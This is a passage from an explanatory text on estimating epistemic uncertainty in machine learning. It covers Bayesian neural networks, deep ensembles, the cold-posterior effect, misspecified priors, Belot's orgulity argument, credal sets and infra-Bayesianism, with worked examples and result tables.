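### When repeated labels exist

When several people label the same input, the resulting uncertainty estimate measures how well the network can predict their answers. If every doctor misreads a certain kind of scan in the same way, a network that has learned to predict their readings will output no uncertainty for those scans.

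Repeated labels are easiest to get when a small model learns to imitate a large one, because engineers can sample the large model as often as they like. They don't exist for events that happen only once, such as a patient's recovery.

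## Bayesian neural networks and ensembles

Repeated labels are scarce, so most methods for estimating a network's epistemic uncertainty keep several theories and measure how much their forecasts differ. For a neural network, a theory is one complete setting of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A Bayesian neural network has a posterior over all these settings. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a network of useful size, and the approximations differ widely in what they leave out.

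### The posterior over weights

The usual prior gives each weight an independent bell curve centred on zero. The likelihood of a setting is the product of the probabilities it gives to the right answers in the training data. Taking minus the logarithm of Bayes' rule gives

−log posterior = total log loss on the training data + penalty on large weights + constant.

When ordinary training penalises large weights, the penalty corresponds to the prior, so training looks for the single most probable setting of the weights, as Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) explain in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* A Bayesian forecast instead averages the forecasts of all settings, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

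The constant is the logarithm of P(data), and P(data) is an average over every possible setting of the weights. A toy network with 100 weights that each take one of ten values would have 10^100 settings. Real networks have far more weights, which vary continuously, and no formula gives the average.

Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b. The prior for each is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the data show that a + b equals 1, give or take 0.1. The data contain no information about a − b, so its standard deviation is still 1.41, as it was under the prior. The posterior is a long, thin ridge. If the forecast for a new input depends on a − b, it should be very uncertain, and an approximation needs to preserve that uncertainty.

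### Five approximations

Markov chain Monte Carlo draws settings from the posterior by moving randomly between them. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) explains that the method needs only a function proportional to the posterior, because the constant cancels when the sampler compares two settings. If a proposed setting is half as probable as the current one, the sampler moves there half the time, and if it is more probable, the sampler always moves. In the long run, it visits settings in proportion to their posterior probabilities. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) makes long moves by simulating a particle that slides over the posterior's surface. Other samplers run faster by estimating the surface's slope from small batches of data and often skipping the check on each move, but these shortcuts bias them.

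Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions and finds the member that best fits the posterior. The usual family gives each weight an independent bell curve, so it can't represent a ridge. In the two-weight example, the standard deviation of a − b is 0.14 in the best fit instead of 1.41, so the forecast that should be very uncertain looks ten times more certain than it should.

The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve to the posterior around the weights of an ordinary trained network, using the curvature there. It can represent the ridge, and in this example it is exact. But the full curvature for a million weights is a table of a trillion numbers, so engineers simplify it. The approximation also describes only one peak, while a network's posterior has many.

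Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step to reduce overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on after training, runs the same input through the network many times, and treats the varying outputs as approximate draws from the posterior.

A deep ensemble is several networks trained separately on the same data from different random starting weights. Its forecast is the unweighted average of their forecasts.

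A Bayesian average over many draws requires running the network many times for each forecast. An ensemble of ten also needs ten times the storage, while variational inference needs only twice as much and dropout needs no extra storage.

### Ensembles under distribution shift

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested how networks trained by seven methods performed on data increasingly unlike their training data. The researchers distorted photographs in 80 ways, applying 16 types of distortion, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and ImageNet, which has a thousand. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the distorted test sets exceeded.

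| Method | CIFAR-10 median | CIFAR-10 upper quartile | ImageNet median | ImageNet upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | not run | not run |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
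| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method got worse as the distortion increased, but ensembles degraded least. Most of their benefit came from the first five networks. A single network with twice as many filters per layer showed no such benefit, so the ensembles' advantage didn't come only from size. Temperature scaling, which works well on familiar images, was much less useful on distorted ones. On a set of 37 million advertisement records, it gave worse Brier scores under shift than the unscaled network did.

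Variational inference did best on handwritten digits, but Ovadia and colleagues couldn't get it to work well on larger problems. In a test with genetic sequences, they trained classifiers on ten types of bacteria and then mixed in sequences from sixty others. Ensembles did best on this test, but even when they were at least 90% confident, they were right less than 65% of the time.

### Cold posteriors

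Ensembles have no explicit prior, but a more careful Bayesian method does not guarantee better predictions. Wenzel and colleagues sampled from the posteriors of two networks, one that classified CIFAR-10 photographs and one that judged whether film reviews were positive. The Bayesian average predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way, the opposite of what Bayesian theory would suggest.

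Predictions improved a lot when the researchers "cooled" the posterior by raising it to the power 1/T, with a temperature T below 1. This temperature applies to the probabilities of theories, whereas the one in temperature scaling applies to the scores of answers. For the slot-machine player who has won twice, the posterior for "generous" is 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. At T = 0.5 the odds become 9 to 1, or 90%, and at T = 0.1 they become 59,049 to 1. Cooling amounts to counting the prior and every piece of evidence 1/T times.

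On the photographs, temperatures below 0.1 clearly improved both accuracy and log loss, and even T = 0.0001 beat T = 1. On the reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues also found that many earlier papers had used cold posteriors, one of them because of a programming mistake. They knew of no published work in which a Bayesian network performed well at T = 1.

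No forecast is expected to beat the posterior average at T = 1 if the learner's own probabilities are right. So if overcounting the evidence (T < 1) improves forecasts, the prior, the likelihood or the sampling must be wrong. The sampling seemed sound, because the same sampler did best at T = 1 on artificial data drawn from the prior and agreed closely with HMC there.

### Near-exact sampling

A year later, *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) ran HMC on similar networks with 512 specialised processors. Each draw for the photograph classifier took about 70,000 steps, and each step used the whole training set. The three chains together used as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training. On a standard check, the chains were consistent with each other for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on test images, though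 no test can prove that such a sampler has found the whole posterior.

The table compares this reference with methods that need less computation. The corrupted images have the same kinds of distortion as those in the study by Ovadia and colleagues. The last column shows the share of uncorrupted test images on which a method's top prediction matched HMC's.

| Method | Accuracy, normal images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Agreement with HMC |
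|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% (between chains) |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| Cheap sampler (SGLD) | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% |

On normal images, HMC had the best accuracy and log loss at T = 1, with no cooling. Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the cold-posterior effect to data augmentation, which adds randomly flipped and cropped copies of the training images. When they ran Wenzel and colleagues' code without these copies, the effect disappeared.

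The results also support a Bayesian reading of deep ensembles. The ensemble's predictions were closer to HMC's than variational inference's were, even though researchers had often described ensembles as the non-Bayesian alternative to variational inference.

On corrupted images, the ranking reversed. HMC did no better than a single ordinary network and much worse than every other approximation. Among the samplers that need less computation, those that matched HMC more closely were also less robust to corruption.

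### Explanations since 2021

Data augmentation only partly explains the cold posterior effect. Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024) review the later work in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* Kapoor and colleagues showed that the usual way of adding augmented copies undercounts the training data, and that cooling roughly corrects the count. But Nabarro and colleagues built augmentation into the model in a principled way and still saw the effect. Noci and colleagues found that the effect grew as the dataset shrank, which suggests that the prior contributes, since a prior matters more when there are fewer data.

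*Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020) attributes the cold posterior effect to common priors that imply more label noise than there is in benchmark datasets, whose labels people have checked carefully. Aitchison made a related argument based on how the images are selected. If an image enters the dataset only when three people agree on its label, the one recorded label represents three. The likelihood should then be p³ instead of p, which is equivalent to a likelihood temperature of one third. The near-exact samples are evidence against careful labelling as a general explanation, since they came from the same carefully labelled images and showed no need for cooling.

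These accounts share the idea that the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning it fits the training data less closely than it should. Marek and colleagues tried to fix this with a better prior. Changing the width of the bell curves had almost no effect, since posteriors at T = 1 gave low-confidence forecasts on the training images at every width they tried. At T = 1, a prior that directly favours confident forecasts nearly matched the cold posterior's accuracy. They also note that a cold posterior approaches a deep ensemble as T falls to zero, because all the probability gathers at the peaks. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) still described the cold posterior effect as not completely explained.

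### How an accurate posterior fails under shift

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) gives a clearer explanation for the poor results on corrupted images. Its simplest example is a set of handwritten digits whose corner pixels are always black. A black pixel has the value 0, so the weights attached to it are multiplied by 0 and never affect the loss. The data contain no information about these weights, so their posterior is the same as their prior.

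Every draw from the posterior therefore has random weights on the corner pixels. Suppose 100 of these pixels feed into one unit, and the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1. If a corruption raises all 100 pixels from 0 to 1, the unit's input shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. These shifts pass into later layers and damage the forecast. Ordinary training with a penalty drives the same weights to zero, so the trained network ignores the corners.

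The same thing happens with any linear pattern that holds throughout the training inputs, such as two pixels that are always equal. On heavily pixelated photographs, the HMC average scored 44% and an ordinary network scored 69%, even though the HMC average was more than five points better on clean photographs. On digits covered in artificial fog, one Bayesian network did no better than guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90%. Cooling to T = 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise but hurt elsewhere, and made little difference on average.

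The posterior is arguably right, given its prior. The prior allows the corner pixels to matter, and neither the training digits nor more digits from the same source can settle whether they do, so this uncertainty is the kind Young calls mechanism-reducible. The prior leaves out people's knowledge that the corners are irrelevant.

Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that gives little variance to weights in directions where the training inputs never vary, and it improved robustness. The prior in effect assumes that unfamiliar features don't matter. This is true of fog over a digit, but it would be false of ice on the road for a self-driving car trained without examples of ice.

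Even if a posterior is inaccurate under shift, its uncertainty could still help flag unfamiliar inputs. HMC was slightly better than an ensemble at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar ones. It ranked a CIFAR-10 image as more certain than a photograph of a house number 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the ensemble. A method designed for this task scored 99%.

### What an ensemble's disagreement leaves out

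Ensembles' good record concerns their averaged forecasts. Whether the disagreement among their members measures epistemic uncertainty is a separate matter, and Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026) argue in a position paper that current estimates are "fundamentally incomplete". They distinguish five sources of epistemic uncertainty:

- Approximation error arises when no available setting of the network matches the true process.
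- Estimation bias is a systematic error from limited data and from penalties that keep the network simple.
- Data uncertainty arises because another training sample would have given another network.
- Procedural uncertainty comes from random choices in training, such as the starting weights.
- Distributional uncertainty comes from a difference between the training source and the new cases.

For a network that predicts a quantity, the average squared error on cases from the training source splits into three parts:

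expected squared error = noise variance + bias² + variance of the prediction.

The noise is aleatoric, the bias covers the first two sources on the list, and the variance covers data and procedural uncertainty. The position paper gives a similar formula for any proper score. An ensemble's disagreement estimates variance, so it can't detect an error that all the members share.

Worse, the ensemble counts the shared error as noise. Suppose the true average at some input is 5, the noise variance is 1, and all ten networks predict 3. Each network also estimates the noise variance from its squared errors, which average 4 + 1 = 5. The ensemble then reports a noise variance of 5 and almost no ignorance, because the networks agree. The correct values are 1 for the noise variance and 4 for the squared error due to ignorance.

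Jiménez and colleagues show this on artificial data that follow

y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise, with a noise variance of x⁴.

Between x = 0 and x = 0.4 the curve swings up and down more than seven times, with almost no noise. Further right it is smooth but noisy. The researchers trained an ensemble of ten networks, which failed to follow the swings on the left. The ensemble's noise estimate there included the missed swings, and its members' predictions largely agreed. An engineer reading these figures would conclude that more data could not help in that region, although it was the only one where a better fit was possible.

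The position paper also claims that an ensemble captures only the procedural part of the variance, because all its members see the same data. Suppose a coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses, and ten learners each estimate its chance of heads by minimising log loss on these tosses. All ten arrive at 70% whatever their starting points, so their estimates have no variance. A Bayesian posterior from a uniform prior would have a standard deviation of 13 percentage points.

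To measure both halves, the researchers trained 200 networks on the artificial problem, using 10 starting points for each of 20 fresh datasets. They also split 1.2 million New York taxi trips into 100 separate parts and trained five networks on each to predict trip duration. The next table compares the variance among these reference networks with each method's estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

| Method | Artificial, 100 examples | Artificial, 500 examples | Taxi trips |
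|---|---|---|---|
| Reference networks | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.014 |
| HMC | 2.131 | 0.378 | 0.115 |

The ensemble's variance was about a sixth of the reference with 100 examples and about two thirds on the taxi trips. Jiménez and colleagues say that every method's estimates fall systematically below the reference, but the averages for HMC and the Laplace approximation were often far above it. The HMC runs were tiny compared with the one on 512 processors, and the researchers attribute the high estimates to a failure to learn the curve. Their advice to treat estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds therefore suits ensembles better than it suits Bayesian methods in general.

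A Bayesian could also object to the reference, because it measures how much predictions vary across the datasets that might have been observed, whereas a posterior describes what remains unknown given the dataset that was observed. The two are often close, as with the coin, where the frequency of heads in ten tosses has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. They can differ in a large network, and neither includes the bias.

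### Two theorems on disagreement

Young proves two results about what disagreement measures, one for training that fully determines the forecast and one for training that only partly determines it.

The first result uses the hidden bit J from the previous section. All the data come from X = 0 and contain no information about J, while the label at X = 1 matches J 90% of the time. Suppose engineers train networks on many such problems, each with its own J, and score their forecasts for X = 1 with log loss. The best forecast is 50%, the average over both values of J. If the networks are flexible enough to represent this forecast, and training reliably finds it, every member of an ensemble predicts 50%. Their disagreement falls to zero, although the true epistemic uncertainty stays at 0.53 bits. In an ensemble that represented the posterior faithfully, half the members would predict 10% and half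 90%.

In Young's experiment, disagreement within ensembles of eight small networks fell from 0.33 bits at the start to 0.0005 bits after 3,000 times as much training. The theorem's premises fit systems that learn from many separate problems how to predict from a few examples, as language models do to some extent, but not an ordinary ensemble trained once on one dataset.

The second theorem is closer to that case, though it covers only linear models with more weights than training examples and no noise. In the two-weight example, gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes a and b by equal amounts until a + b = 1, so a − b keeps its random starting value. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, a − b has a standard deviation of 0.14 across the ensemble's members. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 10, it is 14. The posterior standard deviation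 of a − b is 1.41 in both cases.

In general, if α is the standard deviation of the starting weights and τ is that of the prior, the ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times the true variance. Engineers choose α to make training run smoothly, so the two variances match only by coincidence. Young confirmed the formula with ensembles of 256 members on a problem with 60 weights and 20 examples, with a typical error of 1.9%.

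This result suggests a fix, which Osband and colleagues described in 2018. If engineers draw the starting weights from the prior and adjust the training to match, the ensemble's members become draws from the posterior. A penalty on large weights instead shrinks every member's weights towards zero along the untouched directions. That helps with foggy digits, but it also removes disagreement about features that the data doesn't constrain.

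Practical ensembles fall between the settings covered by the two theorems, as Young acknowledges. They use nonlinear networks and stop training early, so their disagreement may still rank inputs usefully, but neither theorem guarantees this. The theorems undermine any rule that depends on the amount of disagreement, such as collecting more data until it falls below some threshold.

### Larger models

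Jiménez and colleagues cite Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), who reported that the epistemic uncertainty of Bayesian networks can collapse as the networks grow. One would expect the opposite, since a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. Andreas Kirsch has suggested that a large network behaves like an ensemble of smaller ones. If each network is in effect the average of 100 independent parts, the variance between networks is only a hundredth of the variance between parts. Most of the disagreement is then inside each network, where comparing the final outputs can't reveal it.

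For language models, the more immediate obstacle is the memory and computation that ensembles require. An ensemble of ten models with 30 billion weights each has 300 billion weights to store, and all ten models have to run for every word. Asking one model the same question several times takes fewer resources, but the answers are all draws from a single predictive distribution. They show how spread out that distribution is, not whether another model that fits the training text equally well would give a different distribution.

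An option that takes less computation is to keep the pretrained weights fixed and put a posterior only on an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for a particular task. This posterior can represent the uncertainty that remains after training on the task's examples, but the method still treats everything the model learned in pretraining as certain. When Ovadia and colleagues restricted variational inference to the last layer, it gave almost no improvement over an ordinary network, although their networks were small and had no pretraining.

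Papamarkou and colleagues (2024), who defend the Bayesian approach, argue that research has concentrated too much on accuracy with large image and language datasets. They see more value for Bayesian methods in analyzing scientific data, choosing which data to collect, and learning continually. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that accurate posteriors are worth pursuing, because the ones they computed with HMC gave the best results on most of their problems, but they called HMC impractical for most real uses.

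## Priors, missing hypotheses and sets of probabilities

Even a learner that could compute its posterior exactly, without the approximations that neural networks need, would only be comparing the theories it started with. The probabilities of those theories add up to one even if all of them are false, so the learner can become almost certain of a false theory.

### A coin that fits neither theory

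Take a fair coin and a learner who considers only two theories, that the coin lands heads 30% of the time or 80% of the time. The learner gives each a prior of 50%. Each head then multiplies the odds for the 30% theory by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and each tail multiplies them by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the odds are

(0.375 × 3.5)^50 = 1.3125^50, or about 800,000 to 1.

The learner now forecasts heads at 30%. By the standard formula it has almost no epistemic uncertainty left, and further tosses will only make it more certain. The true process is not among the theories it considers, which is called misspecification. Many Bayesian guarantees, including the harm bounds discussed later, rely on the opposite assumption, called realizability.

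The learner ends up certain of the 30% theory if the true chance of heads is below about 56%, and certain of the 80% theory if it is above. Raising the coin's chance of heads from 55% to 57% therefore moves the learner's eventual forecast from 30% to 80%.

An outside check would catch the error, because if the 30% theory were true, 100 tosses would give 50 or more heads only about once in 45,000 tries. Even a tiny prior on the truth would also have let the learner correct the error, though no amount of data can raise a prior of zero. If the learner had given "fair" a prior of one in a million, the odds for "fair" against the 30% theory would be about 75 to 1 after 200 tosses with 100 heads.

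### Where the posterior goes

The relative entropy from the true process to a theory is the expected extra log loss from forecasting with the theory instead of the true probabilities. For the fair coin, it is 0.087 per toss for the 30% theory and 0.223 for the 80% theory. The difference is 0.136 per toss, or 13.6 over 100 tosses, and e^13.6 is again about 800,000.

Even when none of the theories is true, the posterior tends to gather on those with the lowest relative entropy. But in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) point out that the proofs need much stronger conditions than when one of the theories is true, and they give a simple example where the posterior doesn't do this.

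Each data point in their example depends on a fair coin toss. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is noise around zero. On tails, x and y are both exactly 0. The learner considers polynomials of degree up to 50, including the best curve, which is the flat line y = 0. Its only mistake is to assume that the noise has the same variance at every x.

About half the points lie exactly on the line the learner should find, yet these points cause the poor fit. After 100 points, the posterior's average curve has large swings, and in related experiments the posterior moved to more and more complex curves as data came in. When given only the noisy points, the learner did very well.

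No single theory with constant noise can be exact at x = 0 and noisy elsewhere. An average of many curves can approximate this if they all pass near zero at x = 0 and spread out on either side. This average has a better log loss than the flat line, so the posterior favours the curves that make it up, even though they predict y badly. This is not a problem if the only goal is a good log loss.

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to give the data less weight:

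posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η,

where the learning rate η lies between 0 and 1. At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the learner never learns. (The cold posteriors of the previous section go the other way and count the evidence more than once.) Their SafeBayes method goes through the data in order and picks the η for which theories drawn at random from the posterior would have predicted each next point best. It chose about 0.4 in this example and predicted far better than ordinary Bayesian inference. When the model was correct, it was hardly worse.

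The evidence comes from simulations, and Grünwald and van Ommen say that whether real data behave this way needs further study. A lower learning rate also can't add a missing theory. With η = 0.4, the learner with the fair coin would still give odds of about 230 to 1 for the 30% theory after 100 tosses, and the odds would keep growing.

### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

One might hope that a Bayesian would at least allow for the possibility of this kind of failure. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that she can't, under two premises:

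1. She is coherent, which means that no combination of bets she considers fair would lose her money for certain. Her forecasts then come from one probability distribution over all possible sequences of outcomes.
2. She forecasts one day at a time and learns each outcome before the next forecast.

The theorem applies to any infinite set of test days, provided that the decision to include each day uses only what the forecaster knows the day before. She believes with probability one that the gap between her average forecast and the actual frequency of rain on those days will shrink to zero. If the set consists of the days when she forecasts about a 30% chance of rain, this is ordinary calibration.

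Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature and gives tomorrow's a 50% chance of exceeding it. She must then regard the results as equivalent to independent tosses of a fair coin. If the temperature exceeds her figure on 800 of 1,000 days, she has seen a result to which she gave a probability below 1 in 10^80. The sensible response would be to treat her future "50%" as 80%. But her forecasts already take account of everything she has seen, so she can't assign a second probability to the same event. Dawid concludes that a forecaster who recalibrates in this way is incoherent.

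If the truth is among a Bayesian forecaster's theories, her confidence is usually justified, because her forecasts approach the true probabilities. Otherwise, her confidence may not be justified. Suppose rainy and sunny days alternate, but all her theories treat the days as independent, with a fixed chance of rain. Her forecasts approach 50%, which is calibrated overall, but it never rains on the day after a rainy day. She was certain beforehand that her forecasts would be calibrated on those days too.

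Dawid thought it doubtful, though not impossible, that some prior could be calibrated on every sequence. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can. Whatever the prior, the chance of rain could depend on the forecast x. If x is at most 50%, the chance is x plus 50 percentage points, and otherwise it is 100% minus x. It then rains on 80% of the days with a 30% forecast and on 20% of the days with an 80% forecast. The argument doesn't apply to Foster and Vohra's method because that method randomises its forecasts, whereas the prior and the data completely determine a Bayesian's forecast.

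### Belot's charge of arrogance

Oakes shows that every prior fails somewhere, but perhaps only in rare and contrived cases. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that in some problems failure is the typical outcome, and that a Bayesian must still be certain of success. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.)

The learner sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one bit at a time, and has to judge whether the whole sequence is periodic, meaning that it repeats one block forever. She succeeds if her probability for "periodic" eventually reaches the right side of 50% and stays there. Belot argues as follows:

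1. No finite amount of data settles the question, since any string of bits can continue periodically or not.
2. A reasonable prior should therefore be open-minded. Whatever she has seen, some continuation would raise her probability above 50% and another would lower it below 50%.
3. For any such prior, there are sequences that make her change her mind forever.
4. These sequences are typical, in a sense that comes from topology.
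5. A standard convergence theorem says that she gives them a total probability of zero.
6. So Bayesianism requires her to be certain of success at a task where failure is typical.

A prior from Weatherson's reply to Belot illustrates the third step. It gives half its probability to fair coin tosses and half to periodic sequences, with short repeating blocks more probable than long ones. After 01001001, the probability of "periodic" is about 80%, because the data fit the block 010. If the next bit is 1, which breaks the pattern, the probability falls to about 0.4%. Repeating all nine bits twice more raises it to 99.8%, and another break lowers it again. Alternating breaks and repetitions forever produces a sequence that is not periodic, yet the learner's probability for "periodic" rises above one half infinitely many times.

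We can explain Belot's sense of "typical" with a game in which two players take turns adding blocks of bits to a sequence. A set of sequences is typical if the second player can ensure that the resulting sequence is in the set, whatever the first player does. She can do this here because on each turn she can add bits that raise the learner's probability above 50% and then bits that lower it below 50%.

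Belot objects that a Bayesian isn't allowed to think she might fail. Belot doesn't blame her for failing, since every open-minded method fails on typical sequences. She could refuse to be open-minded, but Belot finds this strange too. Someone watching a possibly chaotic moon would then have to hold that some finite run of observations could settle forever whether its motion is periodic.

The fourth step is the most open to dispute. Kadane, Schervish and colleagues object in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* that Belot's topological standard is self-defeating, because it itself demands extreme opinions, for example about long-run frequencies. In the game, the second player can add a huge run of 1s on one turn and a huge run of 0s on the next, so in a typical sequence the share of 1s never converges. Anyone who took "typical" to mean "probable" would have to be nearly certain that coins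 have no long-run frequency of heads.

How often the problem arises depends on the question the learner is asked. *Pride and Probability* (2024) identifies several classes of problems where convergence to the truth is topologically typical. It also proves that every sufficiently complex class contains problems where convergence is not typical.

### Giving up countable additivity

Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, replies that the argument relies on countable additivity. Under this rule, if no two events in an infinite list can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Some Bayesians accept the rule only for finite lists. The convergence theorem then fails, and a learner may doubt that her opinions will reach the truth. Nielsen and Stewart (2019) develop this reply in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*.

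Suppose a learner must judge which of two machines produced a whole number. One machine gives 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. The other makes every whole number equally likely, so each has probability zero, although together they have probability one. The rule of countable additivity excludes the second machine, because it requires the individual probabilities to sum to the total. Without that rule, the learner can give each machine a prior of 50%.

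Whatever number she sees, she becomes certain that it came from the first machine. The number 17, for instance, has a probability of 1 in 131,072 from the first machine and zero from the second. She knows this before she looks, so she thinks there is a 50% chance that the number will make her certain of something false.

Gong and colleagues prove in *Deceptive Credences* that the modest priors proposed by Elga and by Nielsen and Stewart allow this kind of deception, and argue that such priors shouldn't count as modest. A learner gains little from admitting that she may fail if she can predict that the evidence will mislead her and follows it anyway.

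### Sets of probabilities

Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, gives up the single prior. A learner can instead hold a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions, and apply Bayes' rule to each. An event's lower probability is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and its upper probability is the largest. A common way to choose an action is to compute each action's expected payoff under every distribution and take the one whose lowest expected payoff is highest.

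If a ticket on the fair coin costs 60 cents and pays $1 for tails, the learner who is almost certain of the 30% theory values it at 70 cents. She buys one for every toss, expecting to gain 10 cents each time, but loses 10 cents on average. Another learner assumes only that the chance of heads is between 30% and 80% on each toss and may vary between tosses. Her set of probabilities includes the fair coin's 50%. The lower probability of tails is 20%, so the ticket's worst expected result is a loss of 40 cents, and she doesn't buy it.

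Her caution has a price, because she would also refuse a 45-cent ticket that is worth 50 cents. (She would happily buy a heads ticket and a tails ticket together for 90 cents, since the pair always pays $1.)

Weatherson uses a credal set to answer Belot. Each prior in the set gives half its probability to the open-minded prior described above and spreads the other half over a list of sequences that keep moving that open-minded prior back and forth across 50%. The priors differ in how they spread this second half. The set succeeds only if, from some time on, every prior in it is on the right side of 50%. On a sequence from the list, some priors settle on the right side quickly, but at any given time others will still cross to the wrong side later, so the set fails. The learner is open-minded and, because every prior gives the list a probability of one half, at most 50% confident of success.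 No single countably additive prior allows both.

Weatherson acknowledges the limits of this construction. Once the data contain a block that has repeated twice and begun a third time, the set shrinks to a single prior that assigns probability 1 to success. The set also covers only periodicity, and no rational person would hold it. For example, it leaves out the possibility of a coin that lands on 0 only 20% of the time. Weatherson uses the set to prove that modesty and open-mindedness are compatible, and the proof doesn't require the set to be sensible in other ways. He sketches how a more complicated set might stay modest for longer.

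The answer also depends on the view represented by the whole set being able to differ from what all its priors agree on. Each prior still assigns probability 1 to its own success, and only the set as a whole allows for failure.

### Dilation, caution and arbitrary edges

New evidence can make a credal set less informative whatever the evidence turns out to be, an effect called dilation. Suppose a learner knows nothing about a yes-or-no fact, so the probability of "yes" ranges from 0 to 1 across her set. Someone tosses a fair coin, and a sensor shows whether the result matches the fact, with heads matching "yes" and tails matching "no". Before she reads the sensor, every distribution in her set gives heads a probability of 50%. If the sensor shows a match, heads is now as probable as "yes", so its probability also ranges from 0 to 1. A mismatch produces the same range.

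Suppose a bet wins $3 on heads and loses $2 on tails. Before the sensor reading, the bet's expected gain is 50 cents under every distribution, so she accepts it. After either reading, the worst case is a loss of $2, so she refuses. She would therefore pay not to see the reading, although the sensor is accurate and free.

One reply is that her ignorance after the reading is appropriate, because the coin's result now depends on a fact she knows nothing about. This defends her opinions but not her willingness to pay to avoid information. Another reply is that she should choose a plan before the reading and keep to it. Weatherson notes the view that the best replies to dilation require treating the learner as undecided among the distributions, but he rejects that reading of credal sets. His answer to Belot therefore makes dilation harder to deal with.

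Excessive caution hampers learning as well as betting. Suppose the set contains every equal mixture of fair coin tosses with a prior over periodic sequences that gives each of them some chance. After several hundred 0s in a row, the lower probability of "periodic" is still zero, because some priors in the set gave that sequence an even smaller chance than the fair coin did. No evidence will make this learner confident that the sequence is periodic. She can fix this by leaving out the priors that make her learn too slowly, but she then has to decide which ones those are, much as an ordinary Bayesian has to choose a prior.

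Critics also ask why a set should run from 30% to 80% and not from 29% to 81%. An interval requires two arbitrary numbers instead of the one that a single probability requires. Weatherson treats comparisons, such as being more confident of rain than of snow, as the basic facts about a person's opinions. On this view, the set only records these comparisons, and its edges need no separate justification. An engineer still has to pick edges, but she can check whether moving them would change a decision. With edges of 29% and 81%, the learner would still refuse the 60-cent ticket.

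### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed infra-Bayesianism since 2020 to handle environments too complex for any of an agent's hypotheses to describe fully. In its simplest form, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified.

Suppose an agent has to guess the bits of a sequence in which every second bit copies the one before, while the other bits come from a process too complex for it to model. An ordinary Bayesian needs a theory of the whole sequence, and all of its theories will be false. An infra-Bayesian can use the hypothesis "every second bit is a copy", which is the set of all processes with this property and therefore includes the true one. An agent that acts on this hypothesis guesses at least half of the bits correctly, whatever the other bits are.

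The agent starts with a prior over many such hypotheses and chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected payoff. This is meant to guarantee that, if the true environment belongs to one of the sets, the agent will in the long run do about as well as the best policy for the worst environment in that set. The guarantee requires that the agent can learn which set applies without doing irreversible damage.

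Infra-Bayesianism also changes how the agent updates, which addresses the betting problem caused by dilation. For each distribution in a set, the agent keeps the probability of what it observed and the payoff it would have expected had it observed something else. The table applies this to the bet on heads after the sensor shows a match. The last two rows assume that the agent would have accepted the bet after a mismatch.

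| Choice after "match" | If the fact is "yes" | If the fact is "no" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, counting this reading only | +$3.00 | −$2.00 | −$2.00 |
| Refuse, counting this reading only | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Accept, counting both readings | +$0.50 | +$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| Refuse, counting both readings | −$1.00 | +$1.50 | −$1.00 |

When the agent counts both readings, it accepts the bet, as it planned to before the reading, and has no reason to avoid the sensor. But unlike a Bayesian's posterior, its beliefs after an observation depend on its goals and on what it would have done in situations that didn't arise.

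Infra-Bayesianism weakens the realizability premise. The true environment no longer has to match a single theory, but it still has to lie in one of the sets. A set that contains every possible environment meets this condition automatically, but guarantees only what the agent could get in the worst possible world. Useful guarantees need narrower sets, which may leave out the true environment.

### Building sets into networks

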